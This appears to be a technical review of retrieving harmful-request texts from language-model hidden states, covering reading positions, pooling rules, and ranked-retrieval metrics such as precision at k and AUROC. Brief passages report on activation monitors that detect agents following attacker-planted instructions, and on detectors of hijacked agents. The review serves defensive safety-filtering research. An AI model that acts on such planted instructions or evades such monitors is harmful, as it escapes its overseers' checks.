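# Retrieving target-domain text from a language model's hidden states, and how the reading position affects precision

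## Hidden states, base and aligned models, and the retrieval task

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. To compute these probabilities, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can copy these numbers and use them for other tasks, such as searching a large collection for texts of a certain kind. The kind of text being searched for, such as requests for help with a crime, is called the target domain.

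A model produces hidden states at every position in a text, so the searcher must choose which position to read. Two common choices are the last token of the text and the last token of a prompt that contains the text and asks for a summary or judgement of it. The searcher must also choose between a model trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. No published study appears to vary both choices on safety-related text and report how many of the top-ranked results are correct. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the question.

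### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting useful vectors out of unmodified models, uses the example sentence "The little dog is chasing a cat". A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, the sentence has seven. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. At this stage, "cat" has the same vector it would have in any other text.

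The layers then revise these vectors one after another. In the notation of Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, the vector of a token after layer *l* is

$$r^{l} = \hat{r}^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{r}^{\,l-1}), \qquad \hat{r}^{\,l-1} = r^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(r^{l-1}).$$

The attention step adds information from other tokens to a token's vector *r*. The MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, then adds the result of further computation. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its *r* after that layer.

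Qwen3-8B, one of three open models used in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026), has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The dog sentence therefore produces 252 hidden states, or a little over a million numbers for seven words. A search needs one vector per text, so most of these numbers must be discarded. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers across three architectures and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every embedding task, and that the best layer was often near the middle.

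These models use causal attention, which means that token *t* can draw only on tokens 1 to *t*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet when it writes, and training has to hide them as well. A mask hides them by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later token. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, giving the masked tokens a weight of zero.

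So the hidden state at "is" reflects "The little dog is" and would be the same if the next word were "asleep". Only the hidden state at the last token, "cat", reflects the whole sentence, which is why people who want one vector for a text often use that one.

In Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, three of every four layers let a token attend to only the last 4,096 tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The remaining layers, including the last, have no such limit, so the final token of a longer document can still attend to its beginning, but through fewer layers.

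### What the last token's state holds

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost surely give different last-token states, so in principle that state identifies the whole text. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. But search needs texts of the same kind to have states near one another, and the theorem does not show that they do. Their method for reconstructing a text uses the states at all positions, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

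Training has shaped this state for a different job. At the final layer the model multiplies it by a matrix *U*, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(U^{\top} r^{L}).$$

After "chasing a cat", the model uses the last hidden state to rank a full stop or "through" above thousands of worse continuations. That objective does not directly reward the model for placing the sentence close to other sentences about animals. Mantha writes that the last state "is not trained to summarise a sentence", and his untrained baseline supports this. The baseline answered medical exam questions by picking the option whose plain last-token vector was closest to the question's. With two small models, it got 25.8% and 27.0% right, compared with 25.0% for guessing. The test is harsh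 because the right option in such exams often resembles the question no more than the wrong ones do.

In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) passed raw text embeddings from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models through the unembedding matrix to find which tokens scored highest for each embedding. These were mostly very common tokens that carry little meaning and have little to do with the text. They connect this with an older observation that such embeddings occupy a narrow region of the space, so they are similar even when the texts are not. Causal attention also limits these embeddings. The last token can attend to the whole text, but it gathers much of its information from earlier tokens whose own states were computed from only part of it. Lin and colleagues argue that this leaves the final vector incomplete.

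The state can also carry information about text beyond the next token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted properties of an entire answer, such as its length or the option finally chosen, from the model's states on the prompt alone. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports more modest results. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps of a chain of reasoning, and accuracy generally fell for later steps.

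Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models so that no position received a training signal from later predictions. Models the size of GPT-2 performed only slightly worse, which suggests that whatever their hidden states contain about later text is mostly a by-product of predicting the next token. A model with 2.8 billion parameters performed noticeably worse. The by-product may still be enough for a search, because whether a text is a recipe or a threat affects what comes next, and representing the difference helps a model predict it. Experiments are needed to show how easily a simple score can pick out that difference from everything else in the vector.

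### Base models, aligned models and chat templates

Olmo 3 is convenient for studying what training adds because its developers published the data for every stage. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter version on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, then on 100 billion more from a selected mix, and then on 50 billion from a mix with many long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After a request for help with a burglary, it may produce an answer, but it may just as well produce a second question or a forum reply.

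Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning, was fine-tuned on example answers, then tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. Models trained in broadly this way follow instructions and refuse requests that violate their developer's policies. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) calls them "aligned", a term that describes how they were trained and does not guarantee how they behave.

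Safety examples are a small part of the post-training data. In the fine-tuning set for the 7B Think model, 89,642 of 2,268,468 examples, about 4%, come from safety datasets. The share in the preference pairs is about 6%, and the reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Post-training changes the model's weights but not the number of layers or the length of its hidden-state vectors. Each hidden state in the base model therefore has a counterpart in the aligned model at the same token and layer, so the two can be compared.

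An aligned model's input usually differs, though, because it is placed in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of marker tokens that shows where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that the model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they descend from the same base model, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Many templates also end with a header that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

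The last token of the input may therefore be a chat-template marker rather than part of the text. Hidden states at the marker can still be useful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to hidden states) separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% validation accuracy at the assistant header, and did substantially worse at the last generated token. The header contains none of the conversation's text, but causal attention lets its hidden states draw on everything before it, and the model is about to begin a reply or a refusal at that point. A base model has not been trained to reply or refuse after the header, so a fair comparison with an aligned model must first settle whether to give both models the bare text or the template.

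### The retrieval task

Suppose a developer has a million documents for training a new model and wants to find the ones that contain harmful requests, such as requests for a poison recipe or working malware. The developer has a few examples or a written description of what to look for. There are too many documents to read, so a program scores each one and sorts them by score, and a person reads from the top. Precision at k measures how well the search worked: it is the fraction of the first k documents, where k might be a hundred or a thousand, that contain harmful requests.

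*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) is a public collection of this size, containing a million conversations between users and 25 language models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of them, about 5%, but the true number of harmful conversations is probably higher, since a manual review found many that the tool had missed. Most of the flagged conversations were sexual, and only 863 involved self-harm. A random sample of a thousand conversations would contain, on average, about 54 flagged ones and perhaps one about self-harm, so the difficulty of the search depends heavily on how the developer defines the target.

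Developers already run searches like this with other tools. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers used a list of suspect terms to flag training documents that might contain dangerous biology, then used a small classifier to decide which of those to remove. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few listed terms to reach the classifier. Skipping them saves compute, but a dangerous document that uses unlisted words stays in the training data.

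To retrieve text using hidden states, the developer runs each document once through an existing model with fixed weights and stores one vector per document. This model can be different from the one being trained. At 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, the vectors for a million documents take up about 8 gigabytes. Storing the hidden state of every token at every layer of Qwen3-8B would take about 20 terabytes, even if the documents were only 70 tokens long, the average length of a user's prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

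The developer can score documents by their similarity to a few known harmful requests. The developer runs the requests through the same model and ranks each document by how close its vector is to theirs, usually measured by the angle between them. A written description of the target domain can replace the example requests.

The score can also come from a linear probe, which learns from labelled documents how much weight to give each number in the vector and outputs the weighted sum. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes training such probes on the last token's state, on an average over tokens, or on each token separately.

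*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses a closely related method. It classifies prompts as harmful or benign from the final-layer state of the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, using a six-layer network, which is more flexible than a linear probe. Ranking the prompts by the network's score, with no cut-off, would make the classifier a retrieval system. Either kind of score measures how a model represents a document, not how training on that document would affect a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its system lists the training documents most similar to an output, but the paper does not claim that those documents caused the output.

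### Two different last tokens

The phrase "last token" is confusing because prompt-based methods usually read a last token too. The best-known prompt, from *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023), places the text inside the frame `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "`. The embedding is the hidden state at the final quotation mark, as *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) explains. For the dog sentence, a last-token embedding is the state at "cat", whereas a prompt-based embedding is the state at that quotation mark, several tokens later.

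The hidden state at the quotation mark can draw on the whole sentence and the instruction, and the model must now predict a single word for what the sentence means. The pull towards the next token, which was a problem at "cat", therefore helps retrieval here. A prompt that ends by asking whether the text is a harmful request, yes or no, uses the same approach to get a judgement. Papers often use "last-token pooling" both for reading the last token of the text alone and for reading the last token of a prompt that contains it. Lin and colleagues write the two with the same symbol, and Mantha's program takes the last token of its input in both cases, so a reader has to check what the input was.

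An instruction can also affect the state at "cat", but only if it comes before the text, because that state depends only on "cat" and the tokens before it. A study that puts its instruction first and then reads the state at the text's last token therefore measures something between a reading of the text alone and a reading taken after an instruction. The same is true of a study that reads the text's last token inside a chat template, because the marker for the user's turn comes before the text.

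## Precision at k and other measures of a ranked search

Someone who reads a ranked list from the top wants to find as many targets as possible before stopping. Precision at k, written P@k, measures this directly. Suppose a collection holds $R$ target texts and $r_k$ of them are among the first $k$ in the ranking. Then

$$P@k = \frac{r_k}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{r_k}{R}.$$

Recall at k is the share of all the targets that appear in the first k documents. If the first 100 documents contain 40 harmful requests and the whole collection contains 400, P@100 is 0.4 and recall at 100 is 0.1. A developer needs high precision to collect a sample of bad documents to look at, but high recall to remove all of them.

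A search can reach perfect recall by returning nearly everything. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, tested systems that store facts about a user and fetch the relevant ones for a chatbot. A plain similarity search over about 35 stored facts had a recall of 1.00, but on average only 9% of what it returned was relevant. Flynt designed the test and entered his own system, which got a perfect score, so his ranking of rival products deserves some caution. The similarity search result still shows why recall should be reported with precision.

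P@k cannot exceed $R/k$, because the top k cannot contain more than $R$ targets. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the example of a collection with eight relevant documents, where even a perfect system gets a P@20 of only 0.4. A perfect search for the 863 conversations flagged for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M would have a P@1000 of 0.863. A random ordering gives a P@k equal to the base rate on average, so a P@100 of 0.10 is ten times the chance level if 1% of the collection is harmful, but only twice the chance level if 5% is.

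R-precision avoids the ceiling on P@k by setting k equal to $R$, the number of target texts in the collection, so that a perfect ranking always scores 1. But $R$ is usually unknown when nobody has read the collection. P@k needs labels only for the top k texts, but according to Stanford NLP, it is the least stable of the common measures and averages poorly over queries with different numbers of targets. At k = 10, a single text changes the score by 0.1.

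### Measures of the whole ranking

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the reader moves down the list. The area under it, AUPRC, summarises the curve in one number. Average precision, a common estimate of that area, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of all $R$ targets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which ranks fine-tuning examples partly by their hidden states, reports P@k at several values of k and an AUPRC computed only over the top of the list. An AUPRC truncated in this way is not comparable with one for the full ranking.

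The other common curve is the ROC curve. It plots the true-positive rate (the share of targets that score above a threshold, which is recall again) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-target texts that score above it). The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a random target outscores a random non-target. With $S^+$ and $S^-$ for their scores, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

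$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

so a tie counts as half a success and guessing gives 0.5. TPR at 1% FPR is a single point near the left end of the ROC curve: the share of targets caught by a threshold that also lets through 1% of the non-targets.

Two rankings with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how soon a reader finds the targets. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are targets. Ranking A puts five of them at ranks 1 to 5 and the other five at ranks 106 to 110. Ranking B puts all ten at ranks 51 to 60.

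| Measure | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| P@10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| P@100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Recall at 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.54 | 0.10 |

There are 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of a target and a non-target. Ranking A puts 5 × 100 = 500 of them in the wrong order, and ranking B puts 10 × 50 = 500 in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 9,400/9,900 for both. A person who reads ten texts finds five targets with A and none with B, but a person who reads a hundred does better with B, which ranks all the targets in the top 60. The two ROC curves cross, and *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such measures, notes that AUROC and AUPRC can then rank two systems differently. When they do, AUPRC is higher for the system that does better early in the list.

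*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that swapping a target with the non-target ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the nearer the pair is to the top. The difference comes from how the two measures use false-positive rates. AUROC is one minus the average, over all targets, of the false-positive rate at each target's score. The formula for AUPRC first divides each of those rates by the share of all texts that score higher than the target, which is small near the top of the list.

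McDermott and colleagues reject the claim, made in many papers, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever targets are rare. They recommend AUROC where missing a target is the more serious mistake, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC for information retrieval, where false hits near the top matter most. They also warn that optimizing for AUPRC can favor groups in which targets are more common. In simulations with two groups of data, one with 5% targets and the other with 1%, choosing changes that raised AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. One version of the procedure made the ranking within the 1% group worse. A developer searching forum posts and emails together could have the same problem if harmful requests were much more common in the forum posts.

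With real hidden states, too, a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the top of the list. Gao averaged the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent to predict whether it would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its input. The AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found across base and aligned models that probes with nearly equal AUROC can also differ widely in TPR at 1% FPR.

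How much a low TPR at 1% FPR matters depends on what happens to flagged texts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports low values for its probes on all but one dataset, but argues that 20% to 40% false positives could be reasonable if the flags are only for internal use. Rates that high may be acceptable for a low-compute first filter in front of a stronger model, but on a million documents they would leave a human reader with hundreds of thousands of false hits.

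### Precision and the base rate

AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR do not depend on how rare the targets are, but precision does. Let $p$ be the base rate, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate at some threshold. Out of $N$ texts, $pN$ are targets, and $pNT$ of them score above the threshold. The other $(1-p)N$ texts contribute $(1-p)NF$ false hits. Dividing the correct hits by all the hits gives

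$$\text{precision} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

With $T = 0.80$ and $F = 0.01$, a search of a million documents at a 1% base rate returns 8,000 correct hits and 9,900 false ones, a precision of about 45%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same score and threshold return 800 correct hits and 9,990 false ones, and precision drops to about 7%.

Published evaluations often use test sets in which targets are common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of programs that detect attacks in the logs of AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their detectors, which reads tool logs and not hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.879, a true-positive rate of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. About half of their test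 set was attacks, so the formula gives a precision of 80%. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, precision is 7.6% when 2% of samples are attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% are.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, not the texts within them. In practice, precision also depends on the kind of non-target text. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged harmless logs that resembled attacks about three times as often as ordinary harmless logs. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary logs and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. In a search for harmful requests, the confusing texts might be questions about medication doses or crime fiction.

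A threshold at 1% FPR can also lie far below the part of the list that anyone reads. In the million-document example with 10,000 targets, 9,900 harmless documents score above the threshold, whereas a person reading the top 100 wants at most a few dozen false hits. For P@100 to reach 0.5, at most 50 of the 990,000 harmless documents can be in the top 100, a false-positive rate of about 0.005%.

A small test set cannot establish a false-positive rate that low. Gao shows that to be 95% confident that a threshold's false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, one needs at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless examples. That is 59 examples for a 5% rate, about 300 for 1% and about 60,000 for 0.005%. A probe may therefore have an excellent AUROC on a few hundred prompts while its P@100 on a large collection remains unknown. One can measure P@100 directly by ranking the large collection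 and reading the top 100 results.

### Comparing reading positions

Suppose a study reports a P@100 of 0.6 for the last token of the text and 0.7 for the last token of a prompt. The difference is informative only if both searches used the same collection, the same k and the same target texts. Using the same collection also keeps the base rate and the number of harmless texts easily mistaken for targets constant. AUPRC also depends on the base rate, so values from test sets with different base rates are not directly comparable.

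The layer should be chosen on data separate from the test data. Picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score, because a model with 36 layers gives 36 chances of a lucky result. Llorente-Saguer fitted each score on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chose the layer on another 50 of each, and tested on prompts used for neither step, including three datasets that played no part in fitting or layer choice. He also chose the layer separately for each combination of pooling rule and input format. Using one layer for every reading position would favor whichever position happened to work best at that layer. For prompt-based embeddings, the wording of the prompt must also be chosen, and trying ten wordings on the test set inflates the score just as trying ten layers does.

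Small differences in formatting can ruin a comparison, especially one that uses the last token. The harmful prompts that Llorente-Saguer took from the AdvBench dataset all ended with a full stop, while his benign prompts from Alpaca mostly did not. He removed the final punctuation because a rule that checked for it would otherwise have separated the two sources almost perfectly. The difference would have directly affected a last-token embedding, since the last token of every harmful prompt would have been the full stop.

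Studies also obtain TPR at 1% FPR in different ways. Llorente-Saguer reads it off the test set's ROC curve. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) fixes thresholds on validation data, so the false-positive rate on a test set can differ from the target. In Gao's experiment, thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Fixing thresholds on validation data is closer to real use, but the resulting figures are not directly comparable with those read off a test set's ROC curve. P@k avoids this problem because it requires no threshold.

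A study comparing two reading positions should report a confidence interval for the difference in precision, and the interval should reflect variation between queries. A query here might be an example request or a description of the target domain. Stanford NLP notes that a single system's average precision commonly ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries, and that different systems' scores on one query usually vary less than one system's scores across queries. The study should therefore run both reading positions on the same queries and compute the difference in P@k for each query. A bootstrap then draws queries at random with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. If it includes zero, the study has not shown which position is better.

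A linear probe's ranking depends on the labelled examples it was trained on, rather than on a query. A study can therefore fit the probe several times on different samples and select one fit for each bootstrap draw, as Abbasi and colleagues do for detectors that they trained more than once. Related texts also need to stay together in the resampling, because ten passages from one document carry less information than passages from ten documents. The same is true of the ten attempts that Gao's agents made at each task.

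### Near-duplicates and loose labels

Copies of a text have nearly the same hidden states, so a search that finds one usually finds the others at neighbouring ranks. If 80 users pasted the same harmful prompt into a chatbot, a ranking could reach a P@100 of 0.8 by finding that one prompt. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes a web search topic for which 40 of the 47 relevant documents were near-copies of a single Wikipedia article. Ranking those 40 first would give a P@40 of 1, or 0.025 if repeats counted as irrelevant. It also cites an older analysis of systems submitted to a 2004 search competition, where counting repeats as irrelevant lowered mean average precision by 20% on average.

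Organisers of search competitions now deal with duplicate passages before labelling. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, grouped near-identical passages, had assessors judge one from each group, and gave the other copies the same label. This saves work and keeps the labels consistent, but P@k reflects distinct finds only if each group is also counted just once.

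If some copies have no label, the score is too low instead. In *One Fact, Many Places*, a 2026 study of search in long documents, the benchmark counted only one page as correct, although other pages sometimes held the same fact. On 46 questions of this kind, the keyword method BM25 ranked a correct page first 19.6% of the time under the original labels and 43.5% once the copies also counted. The best image-based method rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, so its lead over BM25 shrank from about 24 points to 13.

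Synthetic safety datasets also repeat sentence forms. They often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands, according to *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on safety filters for Southeast Asian languages. A score that mostly detects commands would have a high P@k on such data but a much lower one on ordinary text.

The labels are often uncertain. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that annotators who relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection used to train safety filters, agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. They judged another 15.2% harmful that had been labelled safe, and the remaining 12.3% safe that had been labelled harmful. Language models used as annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several and found that any two gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples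 from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. A three-point difference between two reading positions could easily depend on who labelled the text.

Label errors do more harm when targets are rare, for the same reason that precision is lower. If 1% of a collection is harmful and the labeller catches all of it but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless texts, about half of the labelled targets are harmless. A search also gets a lower P@k for finding harmful conversations that a moderation tool missed, if the tool's flags serve as the truth. To correct these errors, people can read the top k texts from every reading position being compared, mixed together so that they can't tell which search found which text.

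Relevance judgments need a clear rule for borderline texts. Craswell and colleagues used a four-point scale on which "related" meant that a passage was on the topic but didn't answer the question. They counted this grade as irrelevant in their passage task and relevant in their document task. In a safety search for requests for poison recipes, a news report about a poisoning would be "related". If such reports count as targets, a score that detects only the topic can reach a high P@k without separating reports from requests.

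## Last token, averaging and other ways to make one vector from many

At each layer, a text of $T$ tokens has $T$ hidden states, $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A search usually needs a single vector or score for the whole text, and a pooling rule computes it from these states. The simplest rule keeps only the last token's state. The choice of rule matters most for long documents, where the passage a developer wants to find may be a single sentence.

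### Four pooling rules

Most published work uses one of four rules or a variation on them:

$$v_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad v_{\text{max}}[j] = \max_{t} h_t[j], \qquad v_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t .$$

Max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, where $h_t[j]$ is coordinate $j$ of the hidden state $h_t$ at token $t$. Attention-weighted pooling gives token $t$ the weight $\alpha_t = \exp(q^{\top}h_t) / \sum_s \exp(q^{\top}h_s)$, where $q$ is a vector learned from labelled examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests all four methods.

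A 2,000-token document about gardening might contain a 20-token request for a poison recipe near the middle. Last-token pooling keeps only what the model has carried forward to the end. The last token can attend to the request, but if the document closes with advice on roses, the request may not help predict what comes next, in which case training does little to make the model keep it in the last state. However, the last state can reflect a closing remark that the request came from a detective novel.

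Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, so a 20-token request in a 2,000-token document about gardening makes up 1% of the vector. If a linear probe scores the request's tokens at 5 and the gardening tokens at 0 on average, the document's average score is 0.05, whereas the same request in a 100-token message would give 1. Gardening tokens after the request can attend to it and may score slightly above 0, but the request still gets harder to detect as the document grows. Averaging suits properties that run through a whole text, such as tone, because the quirks of individual tokens cancel out.

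With max pooling, if the request pushes a coordinate far above its usual range, the pooled vector keeps that high value however long the document is. But different coordinates may get their values from different sentences, so the pooled vector may not resemble any state in the text. Max pooling also discards signals that appear as unusually low values, and a single odd token can set a coordinate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of environmental, social and governance content, describes max pooling as more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

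Attention-weighted pooling depends on which tokens $q$ has learned to weight heavily. If $q^{\top}h_t$ is 5 higher for the 20 poison tokens than for the others, each of them gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight, and together they make up 60% of the vector. In a document of a million tokens, they would make up only 0.3%, so learned weights only delay dilution as documents get longer. They also need labelled examples, and a kind of harm missing from those examples may get no extra weight.

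### Pooling before or after scoring

A linear probe with weights $\theta$ can score the pooled vector, or it can score every token and pool the scores. For the mean, the order makes no difference:

$$\theta^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\theta^{\top}h_t .$$

Once the attention weights are set, attention-weighted pooling gives the same score whether a linear probe is applied before or after pooling. With max pooling, the order can change the score. For example, if two tokens have states (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe has weights (1, −1), max pooling the states gives (3, 3), which scores 0. Scoring each token first gives 3 and −3, and the maximum is 3.

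Papers use "max pooling" for two different operations. Llorente-Saguer takes the maximum of each coordinate, while *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* takes the maximum of the token scores. Even with the mean, the order of pooling and scoring matters if the score is not linear, as with a small neural network or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector, so averaging the states first gives tokens with longer vectors more weight.

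The two orders also suit different kinds of search. If a developer stores one pooled vector per document, they can run new queries against it later without running the model again, whereas token scores, or their maximum, can be reused only for the probe that produced them. But token scores show where in the document the signal is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to draw heatmaps over the text, and someone checking the top 100 results could use them to go straight to the suspicious sentence.

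The maximum token score tends to rise with a text's length. If each gardening token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 5 or more, and the tokens are independent, about 1% of harmless 100-token texts will contain such a token, compared with 18% of harmless 2,000-token texts. In a collection of mixed lengths, long harmless documents could therefore fill the top of the ranking and lower P@k. Splitting the documents into passages of equal length before scoring removes this effect of length.

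Another remedy is to average over short windows and take the largest average. With a window of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$\max_{i}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=i}^{i+m-1}\theta^{\top}h_t .$$

With a window of 20 tokens, the poison request still scores 5, but a lone gardening token that scores 5 among zeros raises its window's average to only 0.25. Choosing the window size requires an assumption about how long a harmful passage is. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a softer version, SWiM, which replaces the final maximum with a softmax-weighted combination so that several high-scoring windows can contribute.

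### Comparisons with the last token

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the last token with two alternatives in aligned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. They used no chat template, so the last token belonged to the text itself. Each score came from a single direction, chosen from a range that included the mean-difference direction and versions of it adjusted for the spread within each class.

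| Task and model | AUROC, last token | Change with maximum token score | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

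Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

Six of those eight wins were over the maximum, but that comparison favours the last token. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction on last-token states and then applied it to every token, although states in the middle of a text have a different average and spread. They note that the result does not show how well a direction fitted on all tokens would do. The comparison with the mean is fairer because they fitted a new direction on averaged states. The gap there is much smaller, with the mean significantly worse in two cases and the difference too small to tell which was better in the other four.

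They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review, but the truth of an answer may depend on its final words, which only the last token's hidden state can reflect. All the texts were short, with reviews cut to 120 words, so the experiment does not cover a harmful sentence inside a long document.

Llorente-Saguer got a different result on harmful requests when each reading had its own direction and layer. The figures below are averages over four aligned models with roughly 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

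| Reading | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the bare prompt | 0.972 | 0.693 |
| Maximum of each coordinate, bare prompt | 0.984 | 0.813 |
| Last token of the prompt in its chat template | 0.993 | 0.908 |

Max pooling beat the last token of the bare prompt in all four models, although the confidence intervals for individual models were often more than ten points wide. The last token of the template worked best. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected about 21 more of every 100 harmful prompts than the last token of the bare prompt.

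Other comparisons disagree about which rule is best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token was best for recognising environmental content, and max pooling for social and governance content. EleutherAI trained probes on two small Gemma models. The mean usually beat the last token on one collection of datasets, which included jailbreak prompts, news and product reviews, but usually did worse on another. EleutherAI also reports that in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, last-token probes did worse than every method that combined tokens.

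The differences probably depend on where in the text the evidence lies and on how much labelled data each probe had. Both vary between collections, so a developer has to compare the rules on labelled examples from the collection being searched.

### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer also compared two directions in the four aligned models, with each prompt in its chat template. One direction separates harmful from harmless prompts using max-pooled vectors, and the other does so using last-token vectors. At the same layer, the two were about 73° apart on average. Identical directions would be 0° apart, and unrelated ones would be close to 90° apart because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

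Yet each direction worked well on the other's vectors. The max-pooling direction had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on last-token vectors, and the last-token direction had a mean of 0.940 on max-pooled vectors, compared with 0.99 for each on its own vectors. In two of the models, the best layer differed between the two readings, which complicates the test. In the other two, the best layer was the same, and the directions still had AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.994 on each other's vectors.

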